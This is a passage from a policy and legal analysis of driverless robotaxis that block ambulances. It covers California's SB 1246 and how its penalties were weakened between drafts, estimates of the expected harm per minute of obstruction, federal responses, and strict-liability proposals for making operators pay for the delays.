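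SB 1246, a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese, was originally much tougher. The March 2026 text would have charged an operator $10,000 for each car that blocked or otherwise interfered with an emergency operation, however briefly. Outside emergencies, the operator would have owed $1,000 if a drivable car obstructed the road for more than five minutes and $5,000 if any car did so for more than 30 minutes. After three violations, the state could have suspended the operator's permit or reduced its fleet.

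| Version | Penalty per car for blocking an emergency | Remote staff | Technician at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $10,000, for any length of time | One for every 3 cars | Within 10 minutes |
| May | $10,000, for any length of time | One for every 5 cars | Within a limit set by the DMV |
| June | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes | No fixed ratio | DMV guidelines |
| Enacted | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes from a request for a technician | No fixed ratio | DMV guidelines |

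The Assembly passed the final version of SB 1246 by 65 votes to 11 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 July 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). Until then, cities cannot seek any of its penalties.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, starts the 30 minutes "from the moment an emergency response official requests a local incident technician", a person the company sends to the car. The 30 minutes never start if nobody asks for a technician. They may also not start while a dispatcher is on hold and cannot ask, so a company could benefit from answering slowly. The wording allows that reading, though a judge would probably resist it.

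A company that takes longer than 30 seconds to answer breaks AB 1777, but SB 1246 sets no penalty for that. SB 1246 does allow a penalty of up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a technician immediately when an official asks for one, or when the company learns that a car is stuck and blocking traffic or emergency access. The same penalty applies if a company fails to tell a city immediately where its cars are during a fleetwide breakdown.

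A city attorney or county counsel must sue to collect any of these penalties. The court decides the amount, considering how long the obstruction lasted and its consequences, and may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control. Cortese had wanted cities to collect the penalties much as they collect traffic fines, but staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in April that the wording would probably require a court case. Preparing a lawsuit could easily cost a city more than $10,000.

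### What the enacted fine would miss

The blocked ambulance in Austin shows how the two versions differ, although California law does not apply in Texas. The car was gone about two minutes after a police officer reached it. The March text would have fined the company $10,000 for the obstruction. The enacted law would not penalize the obstruction itself, but the company could be fined up to $5,000 if it failed to send a technician at once. That fine would be odd here, because an officer was already driving the car away.

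The enacted fine would not apply to the Cruise car near Sammy Davis's ambulance either, since the disputed delay was at most a minute and a half. It might not apply even in the case of the ambulance that reached Natoma Street 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo's hotline about the car at 5:28 p.m. and were still calling at 5:55. If they asked for a technician in the first call, the city would have to show that the car was still in the way 30 minutes later, at 5:58, and Waymo could then blame the power cut.

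The senator's own example is also borderline. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from his office, describes a driverless car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, and the penalty requires more than 30 minutes.

Thirty minutes is far too long for the patients who most need fast treatment. If a person in cardiac arrest loses 7 per cent of their remaining chance of survival each minute, about 11 per cent of the original chance is left after half an hour.

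### The argument over the bill

Unions, firefighters, police chiefs and cities supported SB 1246. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) gave the cities' argument for the bill, which was that companies had no duty to send anyone to a stalled car, so local crews could be left to deal with it. Cortese said that responders needed a direct line to someone who could act, "not a corporate voicemail". The service workers' union SEIU California sponsored the bill, and the bill's findings mention both ambulances and drivers who lose their jobs to automation. Some of its provisions make more sense as job protection than as emergency planning.

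The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called one rule "seemingly arbitrary". The rule required any outside firm supplying technicians to employ at least 50 of them, which could rule out a small, nearby towing company. The enacted law also accepts towing firms that already work with the police or other public agencies.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that the legislature should let the new DMV rules take effect before adding to them. Other opponents said that local enforcement would create a patchwork, and that no company could promise a technician within ten minutes in a state where some highway exits are more than 60 miles apart. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* made the same point about distance and traffic, and objected that a fixed staffing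 ratio doesn't account for how often the cars request help.

The foundation was right about the ratio. The Assembly's transportation committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can best supervise about five to seven vehicles, but that research concerned people who watch vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's agents respond to requests. With 3,000 cars on the road, one agent for every five would mean 600 on duty, and Waymo has about 70. Most of the 600 would have little to do on an ordinary day, and whether they could cope with a blackout would depend on how many requests came in at once. SB 1246 instead requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions the company has planned for, and enough staff to respond immediately to every call. This addresses the real problem, but it lets the company decide how many sessions to plan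 for.

The objection about distance is also fair, but it concerns how fast a technician can travel. It does not justify giving an operator 30 minutes without penalty to move a car that is blocking an ambulance, when a remote agent or a police officer can often move it in two. The legislature could have kept a lenient limit for sending people and a strict one for clearing the way. Lawmakers had reason to separate the two, because the transportation committee called a deadline for technicians unreasonable but acknowledged the concern about cars that interfere with an active emergency.

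### How large should the fine be?

If an operator is to bear the full expected cost of its obstructions, the fine should be

fine = expected harm ÷ chance that the operator has to pay it

Three earlier figures give the harm per minute: the $13 million value of a life, the 6.9 per cent of responses that are time-critical, and the added risk of death in the marathon study, which comes to about 0.75 percentage points for each minute of delay. Together they give

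$13 million × 0.069 × 0.0075 ≈ $6,700 per minute

for a blocked ambulance whose patient nobody has identified.

| Length of the block | Expected harm | March text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $13,000 | $10,000 | Nothing |
| 10 minutes | $67,000 | $10,000 | Nothing |
| 30 minutes | $200,000 | $10,000 | Nothing |
| 40 minutes | $270,000 | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

The last column assumes that an official asks for a technician immediately, and it leaves out any penalty for failing to send one. The expected harm is a rough estimate. The true rate per minute may be lower because not all the patients in the marathon study came by ambulance. Nobody knows whether the risk keeps rising at the same pace for 40 minutes.

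The March fine was close to the right size for a typical short obstruction. The middle estimate of expected harm for Waymo's fleet is about $9,000, assuming an obstruction adds one percentage point to a time-critical patient's risk of death. The low and high estimates are about $260 and $100,000, so the match is partly luck. It also depends on the value placed on a life. At $1 million, roughly what a court might award, the expected harm falls to about $520 per minute, and a $10,000 fine would equal the expected harm from 19 minutes of obstruction.

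A $10,000 fine would match the $9,000 only if the operator paid it for nearly every obstruction. If cities collected the fine for one obstruction in five, it would have to be $45,000. Even that rate may be optimistic, because many obstructions probably go unreported and a lawsuit over each one is unlikely.

A flat fine also gives the operator no reason to hurry once it is due. Under the enacted law, the maximum fine is the same whether a car blocks an ambulance for 31 minutes or three hours, though a judge may award less for the shorter block. Before the 30 minutes are up, the company saves nothing by clearing the car in two minutes rather than 29, although the difference could decide whether the patient lives.

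A human driver in California who fails to make way for an ambulance typically pays about $500. An operator might reasonably object to paying 20 times as much for the same obstruction. One reason for the larger fine is that the human driver also risks licence points and, in serious cases, jail, while a company does not. Another is that a company repeats the same mistake across thousands of cars, so a larger fine can change far more behaviour.

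### Texas and San Francisco

Since May 2026, Texas has required companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. A company must confirm that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and it must give the authorities a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

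Only Texas holds that power, which could work like California's restriction on freeway driving. Austin can keep a public list of problems and ask Waymo to stay 1,000 feet away from a major emergency, but the city cannot fine the company for blocking an ambulance or shrink its fleet.

San Francisco has proposed a fee to recover the city's costs of dealing with the cars. Setting the fee by law would avoid the court rulings that usually stop cities from suing for such costs. But under California's constitution, a charge that exceeds the city's reasonable costs generally counts as a tax, which needs voters' approval. If each person's time costs $200 an hour, holding up a four-person engine crew for ten minutes costs the city about $130. A fee of that size would cover the crew's time but do almost nothing to discourage further obstructions.

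### The federal letter and what followed

NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 about cars that had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes. NHTSA (2026) called the failure to respond properly to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases", and told developers to prepare solutions for meetings that month. It named no company, but Axios judged Waymo the obvious target in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

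The letter contained no repair deadline, performance standard or fine. NHTSA did mention its enforcement powers, the strongest of which is to order a recall. A recall requires a defect related to motor vehicle safety, which federal law defines largely in terms of the risk of accidents. A company could argue that a car stopped in front of an ambulance has caused no accident and poses no risk of one. NHTSA could reply that the definition also covers the safety of a vehicle that is not operating, but no court seems to have decided the point.

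Three weeks later, on 30 July, NHTSA announced a package that mostly helped the industry. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA also began work on a national performance standard and asked for comments on new guidance, including on how cars should interact with emergency crews. The guidance is voluntary, so companies can legally ignore it. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, sent its recommendations in September with *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

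Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced a bill in late July that would turn the letter's demands into law. San Francisco's leaders supported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require:

- an emergency line that answers within 30 seconds, starting 90 days after the bill becomes law
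- compliance within two minutes when officials order cars out of an area, for up to 72 hours
- a guide for emergency crews that the company keeps up to date
- minimum standards from NHTSA, within two years, for how cars must support emergency work

Breaches would carry the federal penalties for vehicle safety violations, which now exceed $27,000 each. That is more than California's maximum, and the federal government would not need to show that the car stood still for half an hour. But the bill appears not to have advanced since it was introduced.

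### Could Congress cancel the state rules?

If a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law already requires any state standard for that aspect to be identical. This probably doesn't block California's rules on telephone lines and technicians for now, because NHTSA has no standard specific to autonomous vehicles and the rules concern how a company runs its fleet more than how it builds a car.

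SB 1246 is most vulnerable to federal preemption in its rule for commercial vehicles without manual controls, which requires that remote staff be able to put the car in neutral, move it as responders direct or switch it off. The transportation committee had doubted that the state could regulate the design of an override system, and the enacted version is looser than the original, which required an emergency steering wheel. If NHTSA adopts a national performance standard for the same function, that standard would displace any state rule that differs from it.

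The SELF DRIVE Act was introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff examined in April would override all state and local laws on autonomous vehicles. That could remove California's emergency line and geofencing orders, as well as its fines before they start. It could also remove Texas's licensing rules. The staff called the bill's passage speculative, and it does not appear to have passed since.

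Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, asked Congress on 22 July for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state law, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Companies have good reason to want to avoid fifty different emergency lines, and Mullin's bill shows that a single national rule could be stricter than most state rules. The danger is that Congress cancels the state rules before NHTSA has written a replacement.

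### What the family gets

Penalties under SB 1246 go to the city or county that sues, and permit restrictions produce no money. If an operator paid the maximum fine for blocking the 74-year-old heart patient's ambulance, her family would receive none of it.

They might not even hear about it. From July 2028, companies must record obstructions and send the records to the DMV every quarter, but the DMV has to publish only summary statistics for each company.

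The rules could still help a family that does find out and sues, because a breach could support a claim of negligence per se. The legislature wrote in SB 1246 that immobilised cars threaten the public by "delaying emergency medical services", which makes the law's purpose hard to dispute. An operator that failed to send a technician would then have to justify that failure. The family would still have to prove that the delay caused the death.

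## Should the fleet operator pay for expected harm without proof of fault?

At present, an operator whose robotaxi blocks an ambulance usually pays nothing for the obstruction or for any death that follows. Some legal scholars want companies to pay for the harm their machines do even if nobody at the company was careless. The usual argument for this strict liability is enterprise liability, the principle that a business should bear the accident costs characteristic of its activity. Factory owners once argued that they owed nothing for injuries that were nobody's fault, until American states introduced workers' compensation a century ago. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, think this change improved both safety and compensation, and they want something similar for automated vehicles.

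### Why the operator?

In 1970 the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can reduce them at the lowest cost. A patient in an ambulance can do nothing about a stopped robotaxi. The crew can look for another route, and a dispatcher can order the cars out of an area, but only after somebody notices the problem. The operator decides in advance how a car behaves when its software has low confidence and how many remote agents are there to help. It can also work out from its records how many minutes of delay another agent would prevent. Under Calabresi's approach, the operator would pay for the delays and decide whether hiring more agents was cheaper, so a court would not have to decide whether 70 agents were too few.

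Shavell added in 1980 that strict liability affects how much of an activity people do. If operators pay only when they are careless, a careful operator owes nothing for the harm its cars still cause, and its fares don't reflect that harm, however many cars it runs. Under strict liability, fares would rise and people would take somewhat fewer rides. Waymo gives about 26 million rides a year. If obstructions by its fleet cause 0.35 deaths a year and a life is valued at $13 million, the cost is about 17 cents a ride, which few passengers would notice. At the high estimate of 26 deaths a year, the cost is $13 a ride, and many people would stop using the service.

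An operator can also spread a loss that would ruin a family. Waymo could cover a $1 million award by adding four cents to each ride for a year.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* makes the argument depend on three conditions. First, of the parties the law can influence, the company must be able to avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Second, consumers must have little financial reason to avoid the risky product, which is usually true because their health insurers don't charge them more for using it. Third, the remaining risk must be insurable, so losses should not strike everyone at once. A robotaxi operator clearly meets the first condition. The second holds even more strongly than usual, because the patient never chose to use the car and the passenger bears none of the patient's risk.

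The third condition is less certain, because a power cut can stop hundreds of cars in the same hour. But even if each of the 42 incidents that San Francisco counted during its blackout had blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes, the expected harm would have been about $11 million. An insurer could cover that, unlike the market losses that lead Logue to reject enterprise liability for AI financial advisers.

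### What happens if the operator pays only for collisions?

A one-sided rule could affect the design of a driving system, as in this simple model. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a robotaxi with an ambulance behind it is unsure whether to drive on. Driving on carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision on 900 of these occasions and a 1 in 10 chance on the other 100, and the car can tell which is which. A collision costs $300,000, and each stop costs the operator $30 in staff time and lost fares. These figures are invented, but the expected harm from blocking the ambulance, $9,000, is the middle estimate for Waymo's fleet.

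| Design | Expected collisions | Ambulances blocked | Operator's cost if it pays only for collisions | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 | 1,000 | $30,000 | $9.03 million |
| Drives on when the risk is low | 0.9 | 100 | $273,000 | $1.17 million |
| Always drives on | 10.9 | 0 | $3.27 million | $3.27 million |

An operator that pays only for collisions would choose the car that always stops. It would save $243,000 compared with the car that drives on when the risk is low, while patients would bear $8.1 million more in expected harm.

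More generally, if *p* is the chance of a collision, *C* its cost, *r* the operator's own cost of stopping and *B* the harm that stopping does to other people, the operator minimises its costs by stopping whenever

pC > r

whereas the total cost is lowest if the car stops only when

pC > r + B

When no ambulance is nearby, *B* is usually small and the two rules give nearly the same result. The difference matters on the few occasions when an emergency vehicle needs the road, so a design can look sensible in almost all of a fleet's driving and still be badly wrong then.

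Operators also worry about their permits and their reputation, so the model exaggerates their incentive to stop. Nobody has shown that an operator chose its stopping rule to save money. The stopping incidents that Tandon and colleagues studied, in which fallback planning could put the vehicle's own risk first, fit the model. They also fit the simpler explanation that engineers had not thought enough about ambulances.

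A car can also make the opposite mistake and move when it should wait. An operator that paid for obstructions but not for collisions would pay nothing if its cars always drove on. Charging too much for obstructions also favors that design, even if the operator pays for both. Above about $30,000 per blocked ambulance, the operator's cheapest design always drives on, and it causes about 11 collisions in the model's 1,000 occasions. Real cars have made this mistake. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, and three Waymos drove into a freeway construction closure.

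Any charge between about $270 and $30,000 per blocked ambulance would make the operator choose the design that drives on when the risk is low, so a regulator can be quite wrong about the harm and still get a good result. But estimates of the harm from one obstruction run from $260 to $100,000. At the bottom of that range it would be slightly better for the car always to stop, and at the top it should always drive on.

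### Proposals written for vehicles

Abraham and Rabin propose a federal scheme called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund for anyone who suffers bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of one, and claimants would not have to prove a defect. The fund would cover nearly all medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $1 million for the heirs of someone who dies. In exchange, people could no longer sue the manufacturer over such injuries, except for punitive damages. The scheme would begin when about a quarter of registered vehicles in the United States, or roughly 70 million, are highly automated. Waymo has about 3,000 vehicles.

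All the accident types that Abraham and Rabin list are collisions, though a lawyer could argue that a death behind a stopped robotaxi also arises out of its operation. Their scheme requires "a sufficient causal nexus" between the vehicle's operation and the injury, which the family of the 74-year-old heart patient could hardly show with an 11 per cent chance that the delay killed her. The scheme might even make obstructions more common. Manufacturers would have to pay for collision claims they can now defeat in court but would still pay nothing for most delays, so they would have more reason to make their cars stop.

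Logue's federal statute would work in a similar way but would also charge the companies that deploy AI systems. This helps when one company builds the driving system and another runs the fleet, because the fleet company decides how many remote staff to employ. The statute would cover only injuries arising out of the use of AI, so the heart patient's family would face the same obstacle.

Mark Geistfeld proposed a more lenient rule in 2017. As Abraham and Rabin describe it, a manufacturer would not be liable for a defective design if testing before sale showed that its vehicles were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it had warned consumers about the remaining risk. Abraham and Rabin think this is too easy to satisfy, because a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

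The rule is especially weak for ambulance delays. Waymo's cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they would pass a test based on crashes even if they often blocked ambulances. Warning passengers would not help patients. Regulators could fix the test by including ambulance delays in the safety data, if anyone collected enough information about them.

Vladeck (2014) would apply strict liability only where nobody can trace an accident to a defect or to human carelessness. Everyone who helped to build the vehicle, including the makers of its sensors and software, would then be jointly liable. Vladeck calls this "court-compelled insurance" and gives four reasons for it:

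- The victim is blameless.
- The companies can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices.
- Lawsuits over inexplicable failures waste money.
- A predictable rule may encourage innovation.

Vladeck's rule would apply if a car stopped in front of an ambulance for no reason that anyone could discover. It would not apply to the San Francisco blackout, because engineers can explain why the cars stopped. Even where the rule applies, it would settle only who pays for the car's failure, and the patient's family would still have to prove that the failure killed the patient.

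### Proposals written for AI in general

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards, since programs have no intentions that a court could examine. Companies would have to bear the cost of the risks they impose, including the risk of choosing to use AI. They could not reduce their duty of care by replacing a person with a machine. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Ayres and Balkin apply these ideas to defamation and copyright, but they are also useful when an autonomous car blocks an ambulance. The operator could not escape liability under section 327 of the Restatement by saying that no employee knew of the rescue, because a court would treat the car like a driver who had heard the siren.

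Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company cannot argue that its AI system caused the harm and the company did not, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. It can still argue that something else, such as a heart attack, caused the death. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues against letting developers escape negligence claims on the ground that the particular way their system caused harm was novel or obscure. That would help a family whose ambulance was held up by a queue of cars waiting for a remote agent, but only in showing that the harm was foreseeable.

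Lemley and Casey (2019) ask what a court can usefully order once it has found someone liable. A robot can obey an order only if someone translates it into code, and the translation can go wrong. An order never to block an ambulance might produce a car that mounts the pavement whenever it detects a siren. Lemley and Casey suggest focusing less on moral guilt and more on no-fault systems for compensating victims. Engineers can also build a cost into the calculation that decides whether the car stops, but they would have to interpret a judge's general order. The size of that cost then matters a great deal, as the model shows.

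Law professor Gabriel Weil is concerned with AI disasters so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. He would use punitive damages in smaller cases, where a victim can sue, to make the developer pay in advance for the larger risk. A company could easily afford to pay for obstruction deaths, but families can rarely prove their claims. A court could still use Weil's method by multiplying the damages in the few claims that succeed.

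American constitutional law makes it difficult to use punitive damages to charge the operator for the deaths of patients whose families cannot sue. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. In 2007 it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, which would include these patients. Such an award would also give one family money meant to reflect other people's deaths.

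The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes. Its definition of a catastrophe includes 100 deaths over twelve months, even if they happen one at a time, which is a sensible way to treat diffuse harm. But the bill excludes models built for a single well-defined task, which probably excludes driving systems, and even the high estimate for Waymo's fleet, 26 deaths a year, is below the threshold. A victim who sued would also need to show that the model had caused the harm.

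A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers for faults such as defective design, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill would add little to the design claims a family can already bring against a robotaxi manufacturer.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose AI models, mainly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the company. Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld are involved in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project that draws principles from existing tort law and had produced only a draft by June 2026. The project may influence judges, but because its principles come from existing law, they are unlikely to abandon the usual requirement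 to prove causation.

### Three ways to charge for the risk

Under most of these proposals, the operator would pay only after someone had traced a death to its car. To make the operator pay for untraced deaths, a legislature would have to charge it for the probability of harm, the delay or the driving. The table compares three ways of doing this. The first column uses damages of $1 million per death, and the others use a value of $13 million per life.

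| | Proportionate damages | Charge per blocked minute | Fund financed by mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator pays | About $107,000 for each delayed heart patient who dies | About $6,700 for each minute it blocks an ambulance | About 2 cents for each mile |
| Data needed | Length of the delay, medical records and risk figures for each illness | Positions of the car and the ambulance, and one average figure for harm | Miles driven and an estimate of the fleet's yearly harm |
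| Who gets the money | Bereaved families | The state or city, unless the law says otherwise | Whoever the fund's rules name |
| Ways to game it | Settling quietly, disputing the statistics, relying on families not to find out | Creeping forward so that the car does not count as stopped, or blaming other traffic | Under-reporting miles, or lobbying for a low rate |

Proportionate damages would total less than they should, because few families would file claims. The amounts would also depend on who died. American courts often award less for the death of a retired person, who has lost no wages, although older people need ambulances most. Ramakrishnan warns that the fear of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. An operator that studied how its stops affected patients, for example, would be producing evidence that families could use against it.

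If operators were charged for each minute a car blocked an ambulance, the car's log could be checked against the ambulance's location data, so an operator would gain little by keeping poor records. The operator would pay whether or not the stop was careless. Unlike under California's SB 1246, it would always save money by clearing a car after two minutes instead of ten.

Much would depend on how the law defined a block. A crew that turned off early to avoid a known cluster of stalled robotaxis would lose time without ever coming up behind one. Regulators could account for this by comparing the ambulance's journey time with the usual time for that route, but operators would then argue about how much of the difference was due to other traffic. A city that kept the money would have some reason to exaggerate the delay, so someone independent should calculate it. The state would also have to make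 operators pay in full for collisions, or the charge could lead to cars that drive on too readily.

A mileage charge is the simplest to collect, and it affects how much operators drive, which was Shavell's interest. But an operator that never blocked an ambulance would pay the same rate as one that did so daily. For collisions, Abraham and Rabin address this problem by charging manufacturers according to market share at first, and later according to how often and how much the fund pays out for each manufacturer's vehicles. That second stage would not work for delays if the fund could not identify the victims. The fund could instead base its charges on each operator's blocked minutes.

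Any fund would also have to decide whom to pay. It could spend the money on ambulances instead of paying bereaved families, most of whom were not harmed by the delay. At $60,000 a year for each staff member, the middle estimate of $4.5 million would employ about nine two-person crews round the clock, not counting the vehicles. Those crews might well save more than the 0.35 lives a year thought to be lost because of the obstructions.

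The best arrangement is probably to charge the operator for each minute its vehicles block a road and spend the money on ambulance services, with ordinary lawsuits for the few families who can prove their case. The charge gives the operator a reason to clear the road, and the money benefits the people whom obstructions put at risk. The charge would not compensate families whose relatives died because of a delay, but proportionate damages would do little better.

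### Would it discourage a technology that saves lives?

Waymo's cars probably prevent about four deaths a year in crashes, worth $52 million at $13 million each. Nearly all of that benefit goes to people who pay the company nothing. An operator that had to pay for all the harm it did and received nothing for the harm it prevented would run too few cars. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to others is especially strong here because the benefit is much larger than the middle estimate of the harm.

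Excusing operators from the charge would be a bad solution, because an operator that owed nothing for a blocked ambulance would have no financial reason to move the car. A government that wanted to reward safer driving could pay for each crash avoided and still charge for each minute of obstruction, so the operator would gain from improving either record. Another reason to keep the two records separate is that Koopman and Widen treat a good overall balance of risk as only one of several conditions for an acceptable vehicle. Another condition is that the vehicle should not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and a patient in an ambulance is among the most vulnerable road users.

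Some critics expect strict liability to slow the spread of autonomous vehicles, which would mean more crashes in the meantime. Abraham and Rabin think the effect would be minimal, because the likely profits are so large and payments into a fund are more predictable than lawsuits. If the charge is 17 cents a ride, they are surely right. A charge of $13 a ride would slow robotaxi growth considerably, but obstructions would then be causing more deaths than the cars prevented, so slower growth would be justified until operators fixed the problem. The charge is therefore less risky than it looks, if regulators revise the rate as evidence improves.

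The cost of insurance is a separate objection. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that injured people often have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance covers the same losses again, and customers pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. If strict liability reduces accidents only slightly, the people it is meant to protect could end up worse off. This is a serious argument against compensating passengers without proof of fault. It is much weaker for the heart patient, who may never take a robotaxi and so would not pay the higher fares. It hardly applies to a charge that pays for ambulances, because that does not duplicate anyone's insurance.

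### Why should human drivers pay nothing?

A van driver who blocks an ambulance for five minutes may get a ticket but does not pay for the expected harm. If only robotaxi operators paid, their fares would rise, and some passengers would switch to human drivers, who may block ambulances just as often. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey consider the choice between uniform and diverse liability rules a harder problem than the opacity of AI systems. They describe a long movement in tort law away from many different rules. A special charge for robotaxis would go against that trend.

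One way to treat all cars alike is to make carmakers pay for accidents involving any car, including those with human drivers, as Logue proposed in an earlier article for the Cato Institute. That might work for collisions, since carmakers can add automatic brakes to all their vehicles. It would work badly for obstructions, because a van's maker has little influence over where its driver stops.

*Just Strict Liability* makes a moral argument for treating machines differently. People owe one another care, it argues, and a company wrongs others when it gives a task that requires care to a machine that cannot feel any. The operator has removed the driver who, seeing an ambulance in the mirror, might climb the kerb or wave other cars aside. This fairly describes what happened in San Francisco and Austin, but it assumes that human drivers usually help, and some show no care either, parking across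 an ambulance's path and walking away.

A more practical reason to start with robotaxis is that they already record where they stop and for how long, and one company can change the behaviour of thousands of cars with a software update. A charge on every private driver would need far more enforcement and would change behaviour one driver at a time. Delivery companies that track their vans could reasonably come next.

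The charge could also account for the harm that human drivers would have done. The operator would pay for every blocked minute and get a refund for every mile driven, set at the average harm per mile that human drivers do by blocking ambulances. If human drivers did half as much of this harm per mile as robotaxis do on the middle estimate, the refund would be about one cent a mile. An operator whose cars did as much harm per mile as the average human driver would pay nothing overall, but would still save money by clearing each car sooner. Setting the refund would require a count of how often human drivers block ambulances, which cameras and location records in the ambulances could provide.
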